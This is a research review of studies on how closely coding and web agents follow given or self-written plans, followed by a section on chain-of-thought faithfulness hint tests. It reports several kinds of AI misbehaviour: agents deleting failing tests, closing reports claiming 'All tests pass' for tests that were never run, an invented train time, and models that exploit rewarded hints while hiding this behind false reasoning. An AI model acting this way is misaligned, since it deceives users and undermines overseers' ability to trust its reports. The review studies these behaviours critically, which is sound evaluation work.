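*Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026; the latest version of *From Plan to Action*) measures how closely agents follow plans they are given. The researchers gave SWE-agent real bug reports, varied the plan in its prompt, and compared what it did with the plan.

### One plan in eight versions

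The bug reports come from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues from open-source projects, and SWE-bench Pro has harder issues that are less likely to have leaked into training data. The agent ran on each of four models: GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI; DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights; DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model also from DeepSeek; and Devstral-small, a small coding model.

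The standard plan, as in the running example, is to read (N), write a reproducing test (R), patch (P) and validate (V). The other settings alter this plan. In the table, G means running the repository's existing tests and S means summarising the changes.

| Setting | Plan in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Standard | N, R, P, V |
| No plan | None |
| No reproduction | N, P, V |
| No validation | N, R, P |
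| Existing tests added | G, N, R, P, V, G |
| Summary added | N, R, P, V, S |
| Reordered | N, P, R, V |
| Reminders | N, R, P, V, repeated every five steps |

The full study has 21,120 runs, which equals ten runs for each of four models on each of 528 issues. The ten would be one run per setting plus two repeats of the standard plan. The abstract's figure of 16,991 seems to leave out the repeats. Only 31 of the issues are from SWE-bench Pro, so nearly all the evidence comes from the easier benchmark.

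### Four compliance scores

Fixed rules assign each action to a phase, and two people who labelled a sample agreed with them almost perfectly. Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan and $T$ the set of phases in the trace, including any that the plan does not mention. Plan phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occur at least once:

$$\text{PPC} = \frac{|\Phi \cap T|}{|\Phi|}$$

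For plan order compliance, let $i_k$ be the position at which the plan's $k$-th phase first appears in the trace, and let $m$ be the number of phases in the plan. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which here means the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order:

$$\text{POC} = \frac{\text{LIS}(i_1, \dots, i_m)}{m}$$

Plan phase fidelity falls when the trace contains kinds of action from outside the plan:

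$$\text{PPF} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup T|}$$

Overall plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero:

$$\text{PC} = (\text{PPC} \cdot \text{POC} \cdot \text{PPF})^{1/3}$$

Trace A (N, P, X, V) covers three of the four phases in the planned order and adds one kind of action, deleting a failing test (X). Trace B (R, N, P, V) covers all four phases and adds nothing, but only three of them follow the planned order.

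| | Phases | Order | Fidelity | Overall | Alignment fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Trace B | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Alignment fitness gave the two runs the same score because it counts a swap as one addition and one omission. In the compliance formulas, a misplaced phase lowers only the order score, while a skipped phase lowers both the phase score and the order score because it can't be counted as in order.

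Most of the gap between the two traces comes from the test that the agent in trace A never wrote. Without the deletion, trace A would score 0.83, still below trace B. With the study's narrower V, which excludes existing tests, trace A would score at most about 0.58.

Because the formulas use only the first appearance of each phase, repeating a phase doesn't change the score. An agent that skips the reproducing test scores 0.83 whether it reads one file or 37, whereas extra reading raised its alignment fitness. The formulas also miss some serious problems for the same reason. The run N, R, P, V, P ends with an untested patch and gets a perfect score, and deleting fifty tests lowers the score no more than deleting one. Fidelity alone can also be misleading, because an agent that stops before doing anything has a fidelity of 1.

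### Compliance and success by model

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small went through nearly all the phases in order. It also ran the repository's existing tests, which lowered its fidelity because the plan did not mention them. GPT-5 mini ran existing tests too, and usually skipped the reproducing test. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan's phases (its fidelity was 0.99) but often skipped phases or did them out of order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance of the four. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that running existing tests is good practice, so the lower fidelity of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini is partly due to a fault in the plan.

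They then asked whether the runs that resolved an issue had followed the plan more closely than the runs that failed. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, gave these results:

| Model | Compliance in resolved runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Higher | 0.00001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Higher | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Higher | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | Lower | 0.285 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if compliance and success were unrelated. Only the result for Devstral-small is strong. The result for DeepSeek-R1 would miss the stricter threshold often used when running four tests at once, and the other two are compatible with chance. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say that following the plan helps all the agents.

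Issue difficulty may explain the reversed sign for GPT-5 mini. On easy issues, whose reports often show where the bug is, the model tended to go straight from reading to patching. On hard ones, it followed the plan more closely and failed more often. Difficulty could also distort the comparison for the other models, in either direction.

For DeepSeek-R1, formatting errors may explain part of the link between plan compliance and success. In several settings, many of its runs ended early because the model wrote tool calls in the wrong format. Such a run skips phases of the plan and also fails, so compliance and success fall together even if the plan has no effect.

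### Runs without a plan

With the plan deleted, Devstral-small still followed the same routine in most runs, while GPT-5 mini followed part of it, usually skipping the reproducing test. The two DeepSeek models changed more, and their runs came to consist largely of reading and patching.

A high compliance score is evidence that an agent followed its plan only when compared with the score the agent gets without seeing the plan. If an agent scored 0.92 with the plan and 0.90 against the same plan without having seen it, the plan could account for only 0.02 of the score. This comparison measures only the effect of the plan as a whole, and showing that a particular step caused a particular action requires more direct interventions.

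All four models resolved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose default behavior already resembled the plan, and large for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1. Even a partly followed plan may have kept the DeepSeek models from stopping too soon, since their runs were also shorter without it.

GPT-5 mini resolved 34 issues only when it had no plan, Devstral-small 28, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. Liu and colleagues read these runs and found that the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test to reproduce the bug, which it then repeatedly tried to satisfy. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and patched the bug correctly. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model may have remembered the fix from training.

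Chance accounts for many of these cases. Across three runs with the standard plan, the outcome changed on about a fifth of the issues for GPT-5 mini and more than two fifths for DeepSeek-R1. When Liu and colleagues kept only issues with the same outcome in all three runs, the counts fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7. Some of those may still be luck because, judging by the total number of runs, they apparently repeated only the standard plan. If an agent solves an issue one time in five with or without a plan, it has a 51% chance of failing all three standard runs, and then a 20% chance of solving the issue in the single no-plan run.

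### Removing, adding and moving phases

Removing the reproducing test from the plan lowered every model's success. It also gave the clearest evidence that plans influence even models with strong habits. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproducing tests less consistently with a plan that omitted them than with no plan, apparently because the omission worked as an instruction to skip them.

Removing the validation phase from the plan hurt GPT-5 mini's performance badly, since it normally used that phase to catch and repair bad patches. DeepSeek-V3, which seldom validated without a plan anyway, saw its performance fall only slightly. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. This conclusion is too general, because DeepSeek-V3's performance fell more when they removed the whole plan than when they removed only validation. The figures for DeepSeek-R1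 are hard to use because 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase contained malformed tool calls.

Adding good practice to the plan did not help either. Telling agents to run the existing tests at the start and end changed little for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already did something similar. DeepSeek-V3 did worse, probably because the long test output early in the run drew it into problems with the test environment. Asking for a summary at the end made almost no difference, except to DeepSeek-R1, which made malformed tool calls in 413 runs. The summary has no bearing on the repair, and asking for it should not affect how a model formats its commands, so DeepSeek-R1 may have been reacting to any change in the prompt rather than to the plan's content.

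When the plan put the patch before the test, Devstral-small kept writing the test first. Its order compliance in resolved runs was 0.75, exactly the score for swapping those two steps and otherwise following the plan's order. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents overriding a poor order in favour of a better one, but a fixed habit of writing the test first would produce the same traces. Under this plan, success fell moderately for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek-V3 resolved 196 issues, up from 191, but showed no gain on the issues with stable outcomes.

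### Why the agents departed from the plan

Liu and colleagues propose four causes, and their evidence for each is of very different strength.

Habit is the best-supported explanation for why agents depart from the plan. In the runs without a plan, each model followed a default routine, and the departures mostly resemble that routine. It is reasonable to infer that the routine comes from training, but nobody in the study altered or inspected the training.

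Another is the crowded context of a long run. Liu and colleagues tested this by inserting the plan again every five steps. They report that the reminders reduced violations and improved success, including on the issues with stable outcomes. With reminders, compliance was as follows:

| Model | Phases covered, resolved | Phases covered, unresolved | Overall, resolved | Overall, unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
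| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini still left out more than a quarter of the phases on average even though it had seen the plan within the last five steps. The differences between models are also the opposite of what crowding would cause. Devstral-small averaged 86 distinct actions per run and had the best phase coverage, while the DeepSeek models averaged about 15 and skipped far more. The reminders may also have worked by adding emphasis, since repeating an instruction makes it more prominent as well as more recent. Separating the two effects would require runs in which the context grows but the number of repetitions stays the same.

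Agents can also be reminded when they go off course instead of on a fixed schedule. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a follow-up, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*. Their rule-based monitor sends a message when, for instance, the agent writes a patch before looking for the bug or submits an untested patch. It also reacts to loops and long stalls, and it can block the more serious actions up to five times in a row. On the Python issues of SWE-bench Pro, fixed messages raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points across three models. Custom advice from a stronger model raised it by 5 to 15 points, but that advice often concerned the bug itself, so the larger gain is weak evidence for the value of following the plan.

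The third proposed cause is contamination, meaning the model saw the benchmark's issues or successful runs on them during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. When Liu and colleagues switched to SWE-bench Pro, compliance fell by 13% on average. The DeepSeek models in particular kept alternating between reading and patching and often did not reach validation.

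This result is consistent with familiarity having inflated compliance on the older benchmark, but SWE-bench Pro is also harder, and that alone could keep an agent from reaching the last phase. Contamination could also affect compliance in either direction, because a model that has memorised the fix can skip straight to the patch, while one trained on successful runs may reproduce the whole routine. At least one model had resolved each of the 31 issues under the standard plan, so any comparison of success between settings favours that plan.

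The last cause, training that rewards short-term results, is conjecture. Liu and colleagues suggest it to explain DeepSeek-R1's malformed tool calls and cite known problems with reinforcement learning, but they did not test it.

### Newer models and other procedures

The four models were old by the end of 2026. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, the version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, GPT-5 mini from August 2025 and Devstral-small from December 2025. On a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-5 mini scores 144 at its high reasoning setting and DeepSeek-R1 scores 140. The best model of March 2025 scored about 145, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the best models of December 2026 would be more than 20 points ahead of GPT-5 mini. On SWE-bench Pro, the models that Liu and colleagues tested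 had success rates near zero on many issues, while OpenAI reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months.

Some later models follow the coding plan more reliably. In the follow-up study, the monitor detected plan violations by DeepSeek-V3 on 80.7% of the SWE-bench Pro issues, compared with 1.9% for MiniMax-M2.5, a newer coding model. MiniMax-M2.5 also resolved more than twice as many issues without help. Skipping the reproducing test does not count as a violation here, so these rates cover fewer kinds of departure from the plan than the compliance scores do.

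Results for business procedures are more mixed. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four open-weight models written procedures for tasks such as classifying dangerous goods. They counted a run as following the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools, in any order. With the whole procedure in the prompt, between 76% and 95% of runs passed, depending on the model. When a server released one step at a time, 95% to 99% passed, but the runs cost two to three times as much. Part of that gain comes from the server withholding each step until the agent reports finishing the previous one.

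The low threshold matters because, for the two models that already complied most, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5, the share of runs that called every expected tool fell slightly under step-by-step delivery, from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%. These figures are uncertain because the benchmark does not list the tools each task requires. Many correct answers also did not depend on following the procedure. In one domain, checks on business customers, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers under the full prompt came from runs that did not meet even the low threshold.

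Bug fixing may also make agents look better at keeping steps in order than they are. An agent can't test a patch it hasn't written, so the task enforces much of the sequence. In the runs with reminders, order compliance was at most 0.05 below phase compliance, which means nearly all the points lost for order came from skipped phases.

Elkoussy and Perez removed most of this support by using arithmetic tools with names like "tool_a" in procedures that no model would have learned as a routine. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on six aspects of compliance. Every model did worst on the overall sequence of calls, with pass rates from 11% to 69%. Some of these failures may be harmless, since they include cases where a model sent several calls at once instead of one after another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of the sequence checks but gave the right answer 94%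 of the time, while Qwen3-Next-80B had the best sequence score and was right 43% of the time.

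## How often agents carry out plans they wrote themselves

In the most thorough controlled study of declared plans, Oota and colleagues found that a model that was free to ignore its plan usually failed to carry out all the steps in order. Agents might follow their own plans more closely than a developer's because they chose the steps themselves. But a declared plan is new in every run, whereas the routine that Liu and colleagues gave their coding agents resembled what some of those agents did anyway.

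### Four planning modes

Oota and colleagues tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They used 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and website tasks from WebArena (204) and Mind2Web (1,341). The models worked with no plan, with their own plan in the context, or with a program that enforced the plan. Most results are averages over three repetitions.

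Before writing a plan, the model picks one of four modes:

- **Predefined**: a fixed list of steps, which the agent may not change once it starts.
- **Sequential**: a list of steps that the agent may revise after seeing the result of each one.
- **Hierarchical**: a few subgoals, which the agent splits into smaller steps as it reaches them.
- **Search**: up to four competing plans. The agent tries each from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best attempt without seeing the benchmark's verdict.

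In the running example, a predefined plan would commit the coding agent to steps N, R, P, V. A sequential plan could start with the same list but drop R if the repository had no way to run new tests. A search plan might try three patches, each for a different suspected cause. In the enforced condition, each mode has its own program, called an executor, that hands out the steps.

### Order and adherence

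The order check applies only to runs with the plan in the agent's context. A run passes if the agent completes every scorable step in the order the plan gives, even if it also takes other actions. Adherence, by contrast, counts completed steps in any order. People agree only modestly with the order check's results.

Trace A (N, P, X, V) fails the order check because the reproducing test is missing, and its adherence is 0.75. Trace B (R, N, P, V) fails the check because that test comes too early, but its adherence is 1. The run N, R, P, X, V passes the order check and has an adherence of 1, although the agent deletes a failing test after patching.

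An agent can carry out most of its plan and still have a low pass rate on the order check. In ALFWorld runs where DeepSeek-V4 had its plan in context, its plans averaged 6.2 steps and it passed 27% of the time. An agent with an independent 81% chance of carrying out each step correctly would pass about as often.

### How often the order survives

The table shows the percentage of runs that passed the order check, first overall and then by the number of steps in the plan.

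| Benchmark | Model | Steps per plan | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 6.2 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 6.1 | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 7.6 | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 4.8 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 4.8 | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
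| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 5.7 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 4.8 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.1 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 6.7 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 5.6 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

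Oota and colleagues give a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, but their figure for Gemma-4 on SWE-bench is 12.1%. Their text also differs from the table on WebArena. In the text, they report pass rates of 65.6% to 69.1% and plans of 3.3 to 3.8 steps, and they describe the benchmark as an easy case because its plans are short. In the table, WebArena plans are about as long as the others, so length can't explain why agents follow them so much more often. The matching rules might explain the difference, since each benchmark has its own and the comparison with human annotators covered only ALFWorld.

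Longer plans fail more often, partly because an agent passes only if it carries out every step. On Mind2Web, Gemma-4 passed 24.8% of the time when its plan had four or five steps. If its chance of carrying out each step stayed the same, it would pass about 13% of the time with six or seven steps, and it did. On ALFWorld, the same calculation predicts a fall from 49.6% to about 36%, but the actual rate was 4.8%, so something besides the number of steps makes those plans harder to follow. The limit of 24 actions per run may contribute, because a long plan leaves few actions for exploring. The planning mode probably matters too. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4's sequential plans averaged 4.3 steps and it followed their order 49.4% of the time, while its hierarchical plans averaged 10 steps and it followed their order 0.8% of the time.

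A model that picks the sequential mode indicates that it may change later steps, but the check still requires it to follow its original list. At least 107 of DeepSeek-V4's 134 plans in each ALFWorld repetition were sequential, so many of its failures there may be changes that the mode allows.

Revision doesn't explain the failures of predefined plans, which can't be revised. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept the order of its predefined plans in 29.0% of runs, compared with 56.6% for its sequential plans, although the two kinds were of similar length. Qwen3.6 also kept predefined plans less often than sequential ones on Mind2Web. On SWE-bench, both models kept predefined plans slightly more often. The model chose the kind of plan for each task, so the tasks may differ in difficulty, but the results don't consistently suggest that declaring a fixed plan makes an agent more likely to keep it.

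One possible reason agents don't follow their plans is that a plan soon loses influence. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) found that a plan's effect on one model's internal state fell by a factor of about four between the first action and the second.

### Declared plans in real use

Oota and colleagues don't report how many steps agents skipped when the plan was merely in the context. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) provide an estimate from real work in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. They analysed 5,851 coding sessions that developers had recorded in their own repositories, mostly with Claude Code. They could recover both a plan and a log of actions for 2,646 of these sessions.

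They sorted planned steps and logged actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. For a plan $P$ and a log $L$, they defined divergence as

$$\text{Div}(P, L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of types that occurs in the same order in both. The average was 0.357, which means that about a third of the planned steps had no match in the right order. Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, by a measure that counts types of action rather than particular ones.

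Grouping actions into six types can hide many departures from the plan. If an agent plans N, R, P, V but skips writing the test and patches the code in two edits, its divergence is 0, because writing a test and patching both count as "writing". The typical log also has 59 actions for a plan of six steps, so many matches will occur by chance. Both problems make divergence look smaller than it is. Errors in the extracted plans make it look larger. A language model extracted them, and in a hand-checked sample about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the agent's text. The size of the gap between plans and actions is therefore uncertain, but it is clear that agents in ordinary use often leave planned work undone.

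Developers were no more likely to later change or remove the agent's code from sessions with more divergence (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). This is a crude test of quality, because developers change code for many reasons, but it doesn't support treating divergence as a warning of bad code.

A developer who reads only the agent's closing report may not notice that the agent departed from its plan, because the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some reports also included claims that the log did not support, such as "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

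Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found a correlation of 0.55 between how far an agent diverged from its plan and how much its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this correlation follows from their formulas. When the log contains the whole plan in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the report can't score as closer to the plan. This limit weakens as divergence grows. The correlation therefore probably overstates how far agents change their account of what they did to fit the plan.

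### How much of an enforced plan agents complete

In runs with an executor, DeepSeek-V4's adherence scores were:

| Mode | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Sequential | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Hierarchical | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Search | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The sequential and search scores are less impressive than they look. A sequential agent can reach a high score by revising its plan. For search, the unit appears to be a whole candidate plan rather than a step, since the number of "planned units" per task equals the number of candidates. If so, a score of 1.00 means only that the agent tried every candidate.

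The predefined and hierarchical scores are more informative, and on SWE-bench they are very low. In hierarchical mode, DeepSeek-V4 completed on average about 2 of 13.7 planned steps and finished the whole plan in 0.5% of runs. Yet it fixed 44% of the bugs, its best result in any mode. Some of the unfinished steps were probably unnecessary once the bug was fixed. Others may have been impossible because the environment blocked agents from running tests. One of the printed hierarchical plans includes running the full test suite.

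Plan quality did not predict success well either. A judge scored the plans on the scale adapted from Jia and colleagues. On ALFWorld, the correlation between these scores and success was never stronger than 0.181, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in success. DeepSeek-V4's plans scored 2.84 when they were only in the context, and the agent succeeded 48% of the time. Its search plans scored lower, at 2.53, but the agent succeeded 91% of the time.

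The correlation may be weak partly because of how plan quality was measured. Most average scores were above 2.4 out of 3, which leaves little variation, and Jia and colleagues' judge scored plan quality less consistently than the other scale. An ALFWorld plan also gives limited information about whether the agent will succeed, because the agent writes it without knowing where the objects are, and a sensible plan can lead it to the wrong room.

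### What enforcement does for success

The abstract of the study reports that enforcing plans raised success on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. The full results for DeepSeek-V4, as percentages of tasks solved, put that figure in context:

| Condition | ALFWorld | SWE-bench | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 | 5.8 |
| Plan in context | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 | 3.8 |
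| Enforced, predefined | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Enforced, sequential | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 5.3 |
| Enforced, hierarchical | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 | 4.1 |
| Enforced, search | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Enforced, mode chosen by the model | 72.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 | 5.1 |

The 92% comes from forcing the search mode on every task, whatever mode the model would have declared. When the model's choice of mode decided which executor ran, success was 72%. On ALFWorld that is still a large improvement, but on WebArena the same arrangement did slightly worse than leaving the plan in the context. The models were also poor at matching modes to tasks. Randomly shuffling a model's choices among the tasks did not reliably change its success rate.

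The predefined row comes closest to testing the value of keeping to a plan, because its executor goes through a fixed list and changes nothing else. It scored 8 points higher than leaving a plan in the context on ALFWorld, about 1 point higher on both SWE-bench and Mind2Web, and 10 points lower on WebArena. The larger gains come from modes that also split the task into small pieces or try it several times.

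Oota and colleagues checked how much the repeated attempts matter. They ran the agent without a plan three times on each task and let the same kind of judge pick one attempt. They also counted how often at least one of the three succeeded, which is what a perfect judge would achieve. On ALFWorld, the percentages were:

| Model | One attempt | Three attempts, judge picks | Three attempts, perfect pick | Search |
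|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |

For DeepSeek-V4, search scores 48 points higher than a single attempt, and three attempts with a judge close about 9 points of that gap. For Qwen3.6, they close half of the gap, and a perfect judge would close most of it. The main text gives slightly smaller margins for search than the table does. On SWE-bench, three unplanned attempts with a judge did slightly better than search for both models.

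The control isn't an exact match for the rise from 48% to 92%, because it reruns the agent without a plan and because search makes slightly more than three attempts per task. Search also has to produce different plans, for example by guessing different locations for an object, whereas an agent without a plan may look in the same wrong place on all three attempts. Some of the remaining advantage may therefore come from varied guesses, which would help even an agent that followed its plans only loosely. Repetition can't explain hierarchical mode's 84.0%, since that mode makes one attempt, although it calls the model more often than an ordinary run.

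### What enforcement proves

Oota and colleagues did not apply the order check to enforced runs, because the executor forces the steps to run in order. The model's good record in these runs is therefore not evidence that it would follow its plan without the executor.

The executor's records of the steps it handed out don't establish that the actions followed the plan. On ALFWorld, the predefined executor's prompt describes each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and instructs the model to ignore the step if the task needs something else. The prompts for hierarchical and search runs contain similar instructions. Suppose an executor like this hands a coding agent the step "write a failing test" and the agent patches the code instead. The record would still show R and then P, as planned, but the repository would contain no new test. Detecting the mismatch would require comparing the plan with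 the actions, as was done for the unenforced runs.

A developer who needs a strict order could have the program refuse any tool call that doesn't belong to the current step. The plan would then describe what happens more accurately, but the agent would also be prevented from departing from it when that was sensible.

### Repairing a run from its first departure

Enforcement assumes that the plan is worth keeping. Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, instead treat a mismatch between plan and execution as a sign that the rest of the plan needs rewriting. Their method has four stages. The agent writes a plan, inspects the run for the first step that the evidence contradicts, rewrites everything from that step onwards, and checks the final answer against the user's request. If $D_i$ is the divergence between the plan and the run up to step $i$, the repair starts at

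$$i^* = \min\{i : D_i \ge T\}$$

where $T$ is a threshold. The steps before $i^*$ stay as they are, which avoids breaking parts that already work.

One example is a request for a two-day trip with a train leaving between six and seven in the morning. The agent's search returned only a train at 16:30, and the agent made up another at 06:40. The visible errors came later, including a visit to a scenic area after closing time. Correcting only the visit would have left the invented train in place, so the repair had to start at the search.

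The model judges its own divergence in words, since the printed prompts contain no calculation of $D_i$. After every three rounds of tool calls, it receives a prompt to state whether the result was what it expected, which steps remain and whether to change its approach. When a tool call fails, it receives a prompt to diagnose the failure and suggest a different approach, up to three times.

Zhang and colleagues tested PIVOT with five models on travel planning, shopping and GAIA, a set of research questions. When the model judged its own work, PIVOT beat an ordinary agent loop in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 86.0 to 89.3 on travel, from 50.8 to 55.8 on shopping and from 57.0 to 64.8 on GAIA. The 94% relative improvement in the abstract comes from a different version, in which the agent learns from the benchmark's own checker which requirements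 it has missed. With that help, Opus 4.6 reached 98.3 on shopping. Zhang and colleagues describe this version as an upper bound, since real users can't supply such a checker.

Finding the exact step where a run went wrong was hard. Zhang and colleagues kept the first part of a failed run and let a model continue from there. The last point from which the model could still succeed marks where the error became permanent. They could label only 20 cases this way, and in 14 of them that point was in the middle of the run. A single trial came within one step of the majority result only 63% of the time. PIVOT therefore doesn't depend on finding the step precisely.

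When PIVOT's stages were removed one at a time, the average travel-planning score fell by 4.2 points without the inspection stage, 10.8 without the rewriting, 11.4 without the initial plan and 13.3 without the final check. The inspection stage compares execution with the plan, and the final check compares the answer with the user's request. In 27 of 112 failed runs, a rule-based check found that the itinerary contradicted something the agent had looked up. In all 27, the agent had retrieved the correct value but wrote a wrong one when assembling the final answer. The final check also keeps the other stages from lowering the score, at least for the strongest model. Without it, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4, almost ten points less than it did without PIVOT.

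## What chain-of-thought faithfulness tests measure

An agent can carry out every step of its plan without writing down what made it choose that plan. Conformance checking can't detect this omission because it compares the plan only with the actions. Faithfulness tests check whether a model's chain of thought omits or misstates influences on its answer. Researchers developed most of these tests on question-answering models rather than agents, and the faithfulness rates they report depend heavily on how they ran the test.

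### The hint test

The most common test goes back to the 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which biased prompts swayed answers without being mentioned in the explanations. As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts, they used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and one of their biases was a pattern in the position of the answers in the worked examples. Later versions usually go like this:

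1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

$$\frac{\text{switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

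The third step provides evidence that the hint affected the answer, without the tester having to look inside the model. If a model answers that obesity raises the risk of cancer, then switches to "fish" after seeing a hint and defends fish with purely medical arguments, its reasoning has left out the hint that changed its answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave six types of hint to two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average much longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

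Chen and colleagues suspected that a model would be more faithful if it relied more on its reasoning, so they trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct final answers. On MMLU, which covers academic subjects from law to physics, faithfulness at first rose by 63% in relative terms, then levelled off at 28%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose by 41% in relative terms and levelled off at 20%. Much more training did not raise either figure further.

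Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit these hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to get a clean report would be exploiting its grader similarly, and this result suggests that it might not mention the deletion in its reasoning. But the researchers point out that their questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that a model might be unable to hide its real reasons on a task that requires such reasoning.

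### How the rate depends on the hint and the judge

Some of Chen and colleagues' hints pointed to the correct answer. A model that switches to a correct answer may have solved the question on its second attempt, in which case the hint didn't influence it and it had nothing to report. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using only hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times in response to written hints, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged by model from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

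DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the provider may have updated the model. A comparison with a second method shows that the judge matters a great deal. The second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and passed the remaining cases to three other models.

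| Source of the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword rules count reasoning as faithful if it mentions what the professor believes, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The two methods therefore give different rates for the same transcripts. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) concludes that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single number can capture.

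A faithfulness rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. Qwen3.5-27B followed hints in 44.6% of runs and acknowledged 68.3% of those it followed, while Seed-1.6-Flash followed 22.4% and acknowledged 39.7%. Both models therefore followed a hint without acknowledging it in roughly 14% of hinted runs, although Seed-1.6-Flash has a much lower faithfulness rate.

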